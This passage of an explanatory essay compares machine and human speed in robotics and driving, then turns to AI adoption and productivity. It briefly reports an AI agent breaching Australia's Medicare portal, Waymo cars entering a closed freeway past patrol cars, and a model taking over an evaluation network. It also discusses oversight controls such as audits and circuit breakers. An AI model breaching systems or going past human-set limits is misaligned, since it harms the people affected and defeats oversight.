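Faster decisions still help, but the time spent moving limits the gain. A person who reacts in 231 ms and then moves for 500 ms takes 731 ms in all. A machine that reacted instantly and moved its arm at the same speed would take 500 ms, which is 1.46 times as fast, and a faster processor could not increase that ratio.

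### Races between machines and people

In drone racing, people fly small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view. In 2022 Swift, from the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots head to head. It won several races and set the fastest time, with a top speed of about 22 metres per second. Those races took place in a controlled laboratory setting (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*).

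The competition that MonoRace won in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test. The organisers chose the track, gave each autonomous drone a single forward-facing camera, and banned outside help with locating the drones. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. MonoRace beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. Its best official time was 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds, a gap ratio of 1.15. In the final, neither drone recorded a finishing time.

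MonoRace's controller, a tiny neural network, sends new commands to the motors 500 times a second. *Ultra Instinct* estimates that people make about ten decisions a second about where to move. The machine therefore decides about 50 times as often as a person but finishes only 15% faster, partly because its motors take 25 ms to respond to commands that arrive every 2 ms.

MonoRace also had to trade speed against reliability. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of the controller. The most reliable completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time, about 23 seconds, was slower than most of the human times in the knockout. Not every autonomous drone was as fast as MonoRace, which reached 100 km/h on the competition track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry in the same championship that reached 43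 km/h in the main time trial.

Humanoid robots improved much faster at long-distance running. At the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, the winning robot finished in 2:40:42. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that it needed three battery changes. The fastest man in the parallel race for humans finished in 1:02:36, according to iRunFar's *Results of the human vs robot half marathon*.

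A year later, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won in 50:26, faster than the human world record of 57:20. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) adds that Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the end, and people had to help it up.

Faster decisions do not explain the improvement. Lightning steered itself, but another Honor robot, which a person steered by remote control, finished faster, in 48:19. Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that an Honor engineer credited long legs, about 95 cm, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the result reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance, and the remote-controlled robot's faster time supports his view.

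Robots also broke human sprint records at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) gives a time of 9.39 seconds for the 100 metres on the opening day. By the last day the best time was 8.64 seconds, according to The Star's *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026). Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports a time of 38.15 seconds for the 400 metres. It also reports that the opening-day sprinter lost its balance and crashed right after finishing.

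| Contest | Best machine time | Human time | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 1:02:36 (winner that day) | 0.39 |
| Half-marathon, April 2026 (self-steering robots) | 50:26 | 57:20 (world record) | 1.14 |
| Drone race, April 2025 | 16.59 s | 19.14 s (best in the knockout) | 1.15 |
| 400 metres, August 2026 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s (world record) | 1.13 |
| 100 metres, August 2026 | 8.64 s | 9.58 s (world record) | 1.11 |

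The machines' leads over the best people in the world are all between 11% and 15%, far smaller than the ratios in the thousands that trading programs reached. Lightning was 34% faster than the man who won the human race that day in 1:07:47, and most runners would have finished much further behind. Motorcycles have been able to outrun any person for more than a century, but a machine that can do it on two legs and find its own way is new.

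Driverless racing cars were still a few seconds behind human drivers in September 2026, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026). A racing driver's skill is largely knowing how hard the car can brake and corner before the tyres slide, and a short reaction time does not provide that knowledge.

### Table tennis and handling objects

Table tennis tests more of a robot's abilities than running does, because the robot has to track a fast object and hit it accurately. A few years ago, a robot arm from Google DeepMind beat beginners but lost to experts, as Alvy reports in *Un proyecto para construir un robot que juegue al tenis de mesa*. The arm moved on rails, so it did not have to keep its balance.

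By August 2026, humanoids could play table tennis standing on two legs. At the opening of the Robot Games, a robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot played a 20-shot rally with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. A researcher competing at the Games told Qianlong's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) that Ding was feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going. Her shots still went further to each side than it had practised for, and it surprised him by taking big steps to reach them. Two robots had earlier kept up a rally of 77 shots. Both rallies were cooperative, so they don't give a gap ratio against a human opponent.

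The robots in the tournament also had an advantage that human players lack. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that ten high-speed cameras around the table tracked the ball for the robots, which had no onboard cameras.

For an earlier demonstration, AgiBot and Peking University used a camera that samples 20,000 times per second. Yangtse Evening Post's *机器人能跟人一起打乒乓了* (2026) reports their claim that the camera made the robot's visual response ten times faster than usual. Sandberg notes that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor because less light arrives in each interval. At 20,000 samples per second, each sample gets 1/333 as much light as it would at 60 per second.

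A ball moving at 5 metres per second takes about 0.55 seconds to cross a table 2.74 metres long. The camera can take 11,000 samples in that time, but the robot still has to move its 55 kg body into position, which takes most of the remaining time. AgiBot shortened this movement by making the robot light for its height of 1.73 metres and giving its joints a peak torque of nearly 400 newton-metres, about as much as a family car's engine.

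Ordinary work with objects is harder to compare with human performance. Xinhua reports that the Games expanded events simulating work in logistics, hotels and homes, but a sprint record is weak evidence of how well a robot would do that work. Fern says of the half-marathon that it is much less obvious how running ability translates into productivity. Folding a shirt or picking a part out of a bin depends on small adjustments of grip and force that people make too quickly to notice. *Ultra Instinct* observes that everyday human handling looks more intelligent in slow motion.

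A useful test of such work would measure both the time per item and the failure rate, because failures can cancel out any gain in speed. Suppose a person packs a box in 20 seconds. A robot packs boxes much faster but fails on one in ten, and a person needs three minutes to fix each failure. The robot then requires an average of 18 seconds of human time per box, almost as much as packing by hand. If it failed on only one box in a hundred, the human time would fall to 1.8 seconds, and one person could handle about 11 times as many boxes as by hand. In this example, a slow robot with a 1% failure rate would save more labour than an infinitely fast one with a 10% failure rate.

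### Driverless cars and braking

Faster reactions save lives on the road, but only up to a point. A car travelling at 50 km/h and slowing at 8 m/s² needs 12.1 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A person choosing among several responses takes around 650 ms to begin one, and the car covers another 9 metres in that time.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
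| 650 ms | 9.0 m | 21.1 m |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 13.4 m |
| 10 ms | 0.1 m | 12.2 m |
| 0 ms | 0 m | 12.1 m |

If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the human driver in this example hits the child at about 36 km/h. A computer that reacts in 100 ms stops in time. Making the computer ten times faster shortens the stopping distance by only another 1.2 metres, and better tyres or a lower speed would shorten it more. Sandberg describes a similar threshold in the history of driverless cars. Driving decisions take from seconds to tens of seconds, and when computers became fast enough to make them, around 2006, cars could suddenly drive themselves in natural surroundings. Further speedups may improve the driving but don't produce another such jump.

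### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. That is 82% fewer, a gap ratio of 5.6. The figures include every crash involving the car, regardless of who caused it.

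The reduction depends strongly on the type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes account for almost half of the remaining injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can't fully prevent however fast it reacts. As long as people drive the other cars, such crashes limit how far the ratio can rise.

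Waymo has an interest in these results, but the method is public. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on its first 56.7 million miles, matched the human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. The largest correction is for crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a 68% lower crash rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

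There is little sign that this lead is growing exponentially. EVMagz reports that, in data through June 2025, Waymo had 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off than human drivers. A year later the figure was 82%, raising the gap ratio from 4.8 to 5.5. Both figures cover all miles driven up to their date, so they would be slow to reflect a recent improvement.

The ratio for serious injuries has risen more, from about 11 to 19 over the same year. But the 19 comes from dividing about 58 expected crashes by 3 actual ones, so one more crash would lower it to about 14.

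The comparison covers only ordinary streets, and Waymo had trouble on freeways in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that several cars drove into a stretch closed for construction, and one of them tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

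Quick reactions did not help there, because the cars had failed to recognise what the closure and the patrol cars meant. Unlike a single human driver's mistake, this is one that all cars running the same software can make, so a regulator has reason to stop the whole fleet.

### Growth in speed, skills and numbers

There is no long series of measurements of robots' reaction speed. The contests also measure movement, and the longest series for that is the top speed of autonomous racing drones. Bahnam and colleagues list 0.6 metres per second in 2016, 2.5 in 2019, 9.2 in another contest the same year, and about 22 for Swift in 2022. MonoRace reached 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, in 2025.

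| Measure | Period | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of autonomous racing drones | 2016 to 2022 | 0.6 to 22 m/s | 5.2 |
| The same | 2022 to 2025 | 22 to 27.8 m/s | 0.3 |
| Speed of the winning half-marathon robot | April 2025 to April 2026 | 7.9 to 25 km/h | 1.7 |
| Waymo rides per week | May 2023 to April 2025 | 10,000 to 250,000 | 4.6 |
| The same | April 2025 to November 2026 | 250,000 to over 500,000 | about 1 |

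The speed of autonomous drones doubled about every 14 months until 2022 and has hardly risen since. The tracks and the drones differed, so the exact rate means little, but the slowdown came just as the machines reached the speed of the best human pilots. Until then, human pilots could fly faster on comparable tracks, so developers were learning to use speed that the aircraft already had. After that, they needed the aircraft itself to perform better.

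The half-marathon series has only two points. If its growth continued, the winner would run at 80 km/h in 2027, faster than any sprinter, and at 255 km/h in 2028, faster than most cars can go. The growth rate therefore has to fall almost at once.

A robot's range of skills has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for it. The number of events at the Robot Games rose from 26 to 51 in a year, nearly one doubling, but the organisers decide how many events to hold. Robots can gain individual skills quickly. AgiBot's table-tennis project began in April 2026 with a robot that couldn't play, and the Peking University team needed only about ten days to adapt its software from a robot arm to a humanoid. Once one robot has a skill, that skill can be copied as a file to others with the same body. The records don't include a robot equivalent of METR's time horizon, with the same physical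 tasks given to several generations of robots.

The best evidence of exponential growth, at least for a while, is in the number of machines in use. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 to 250,000 in 23 months, doubling about every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. eWeek thought they were likely to reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 there were more than half a million, so the latest doubling took up to 19 months. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 3.6 million by then.

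Waymo's mileage also points to a slowdown. Its total reached 127 million miles by the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 170.7 million by the end of December (Chowdhry, *Waymo*, 2026) and more than 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). With the totals for June 2025 and June 2026, these figures imply about 31, 44, 49 and 51 million miles in successive quarters. The totals probably understate recent growth, because the latest ones cover only five of the areas where Waymo operates. They also include Atlanta only from the March update, which inflates that quarter and makes the next one look flatter. Waymo's 51 million miles a quarter are still only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

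Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. The Robot Games had more than 500 robots in 2025 and 2,056 in 2026, about two doublings, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). Shipments are a better guide than competition entries to how many robots are at work. AgiBot and its rival Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune. AgiBot says it had shipped more than 10,000 in total by June 2026. If it shipped few before 2025, its total roughly doubled in half a year.

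That is one doubling at one company, and a shipped robot may just greet visitors or stand in a laboratory. AgiBot lists reception work among its robots' uses, along with manufacturing and logistics. Each robot also needs motors, joints and batteries, so the number of robots can grow only as fast as factories can build them, however quickly their software spreads.

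## Adoption across the economy

A robot or AI model changes little until someone puts it to work. Economists measure the result mainly by labour productivity, the value of what an economy produces per hour that people work. This measure includes what machines produce but not the hours they run, so it would soar if machines took over more and more of the work. We can compare its growth rate with that of machine ability, though it doesn't give the ratio between machine and human ability.

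### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that we should measure power, "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, although human bodies and brains have hardly changed. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools.

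If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the comparison that matters is between AI alone and people using AI, not between humans and machines. An excavator digs far faster than a person with a shovel, but a person drives it, so people can now dig more. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than people using AI.

They accept that people are slow, and that someone playing chess with a computer's help can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they argue that most work needs neither fast reactions nor long chains of rapid calculation. When work does need speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

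This objection holds only as long as people really direct the machines. Suppose a machine acts a thousand times faster than its user. If the user approves every action, the pair is no faster than the user. If the user only sets the goal, the pair is as fast as the machine, but the user no longer chooses the actions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who must approve everything will either stop checking properly or lose business to less careful rivals, so they recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and tight limits on what each system can access. These controls can work, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010, but the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal was not really a tool extending human power.

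The objection is also compatible with a growing gap between people. If companies that use AI agents double their lead over other companies every year, that lead grows exponentially, even though people run both kinds of company.

### Why adoption might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In a slide presentation, Narayanan pairs each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for adaptation. METR's time horizons are a measure of the first stage, and labour productivity is a measure of the last.

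Safety concerns slow the later stages most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool, made by the company Epic to detect sepsis in hospital patients, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

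Some systems also have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast they can improve. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could let them practise in harder conditions only once they were safe enough in easier ones.

In the August 2024 survey cited in the essay, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was a quarter of that share, or 0.125% to 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done in the hours when they use AI. On the same assumption, using AI in every working hour would raise productivity by 25%. Spread over ten years, this would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling it, and then the extra growth would stop. AI's effect could keep growing exponentially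 only if the gain per hour also kept rising.

### The argument with the AI Futures Project

The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital that wanted sepsis software needed long meetings, an official decision and millions of dollars, but doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals' approval. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

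AI Futures Project adds that AI developers, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average company. If developers can use AI to make much better AI, slow adoption by other companies, such as insurers, won't hold them back. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled fits this part of the argument.

On power, the reply compares intelligence with size. People can argue over whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. By this analogy, a large enough difference in intelligence would make the exact definition irrelevant. That answers the complaint that intelligence is hard to define. It doesn't answer the point about tools unless the machine is so capable that its user contributes nothing, because people control jumbo jets despite being much smaller.

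Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a product can be available without people changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the surveys counted very different things as use.

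They also deny that self-improving AI would remove the limits on adoption, because most of those limits lie outside the AI. A better model doesn't shorten a drug trial or change a regulation. However, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make this more likely.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its central concept is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will spread gradually before strong AGI, and that building and deploying strong AGI within a decade would be far from normal. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many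 jobs for at least 50 years.

Both sides thought the world of early 2029 would probably still look much like that of 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to work alone for long or discover new science independently. Their forecast of AI's abilities already looks too cautious. In 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra worked unaided for a median of 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest network, and AI agents produced new mathematics. This makes 2026 a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economic effects will be slow even when ability grows fast.

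### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks how much work users delegate to it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), and as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude or uses Claude to learn or check something. The figures below are for Claude's chat service.

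| Data from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – |

The first row comes from Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the next two from Anthropic, and the last from PPC Land. Delegation rose until August 2025 and then partly fell back. A share can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%.

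Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate more work to it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of this use was automation. The share had dropped sharply by February 2026, and PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how the workflows are classified.

The chat figures probably understate the growth of delegation, because people have moved delegated work to other products. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, with Claude Code, its programming agent. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but one human instruction in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the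 same kinds of work.

Use is spreading more slowly to new places and jobs. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, almost the same share as three months earlier. Usage per person was becoming more equal across US states, but Anthropic now expected equalization to take five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. Between countries, usage had become slightly more concentrated. These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, so they may miss people who started with a rival's product.

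### Output and jobs in 2026

US labour productivity grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first official estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |
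| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% | 14 years |

Output per hour grows exponentially, but its doubling time is about a hundred times the 3.6 months reported for METR's time horizons. Growth over the latest year was only slightly above the average since 1947. It was well above the rate from 2007 to 2019, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was the strongest since 2020, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

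Business output also grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter, while hours worked did not change. Some of that output may have come from spending on AI itself. Building a data centre adds to economic output whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. Strong growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is changing the rest of the economy.

AI has not yet reduced the total amount of work that people do in US businesses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked have grown by an average of 0.4% a year since late 2019.

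Employers seem to be adjusting to AI mostly by hiring less. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If companies shrink only by not replacing people who leave, employment can't fall faster than people quit or retire, however quickly AI improves.

### Why productivity can lag behind ability

One explanation is that AI is good at a narrow range of work. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's chat service in February 2026, but computing and mathematical occupations account for only 4% of US jobs. If AI doubled these workers' hourly output, the economy could produce the same amount with 2% fewer hours. This would be a one-time rise in labour productivity of about 2%, or somewhat more because these workers are well paid.

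If uneven ability is the main cause, the next few years should bring big productivity gains in software and other work that a program can check, and small ones in nursing or construction. Overall productivity growth would speed up each time models became good at another large field. US manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over a year while productivity in business as a whole rose 2.4%, which fits this pattern. But manufacturing productivity has hardly grown since 2007, so AI may have little to do with the difference.

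Another explanation is bottlenecks, and Anthropic is a good example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports company data showing that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person, including code written and sales closed, also rose. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

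Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs. If human attention remains the bottleneck, agents' working hours will keep multiplying while output per employee rises much more slowly, as Amdahl's law implies. Companies could remove this bottleneck by letting agents act without review, but they would risk more expensive mistakes.

Other bottlenecks lie outside any one company. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in competitive fields such as law, faster work may only lead each side to do more of it. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, the court still decides only one case. Better models would not change that, so productivity in such fields could stay low until the rules change.

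Slow reorganisation is the explanation with the best historical support. Almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. The companies Anthropic interviewed likewise said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work around it. Individuals also need time. In the March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months had success rates about four percentage points higher than newer users, after adjusting for the kind of task and other factors. Some of that difference may be because people who got poor results had stopped using Claude.

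The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects measured productivity to follow a "J-curve", stagnating or dipping before it rises, because companies first spend time and money on retraining and new procedures, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he thought the US was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of sustained growth to confirm it. If he is right, productivity growth should stay well above its long-run average for the rest of the decade, with companies that reorganised early pulling ahead. If AI instead takes as long as electricity did, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the main gains won't arrive until around 2060.

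The statistics also lag. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate of annualised growth for the third quarter, which was officially revised to 4.9% a month later. That revision added 0.3 percentage points to growth for the year, more than the 0.2 points by which the year beat the average since 1947. If measurement is the main problem, later revisions should raise the figures for 2025 and 2026 substantially. Errors of this size could easily hide the beginning of a boom in which output per hour doubled every year, but hardly the boom itself.

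Suppose AI caused all of that 0.2-point excess, and that its contribution doubles every year while everything else adds a steady 2.2%. Productivity would grow 2.6% in 2027, 3.0% in 2028, 3.8% in 2029 and 5.4% in 2030. The first two figures would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year, but the last would be more than twice the long-run average. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with an exponential effect, though slow growth through 2030 would rule out one this fast.

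The speed also matters for workers. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. If the economy grows at up to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. In the scenarios with faster growth than any in history, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers, whose work AI already does best.
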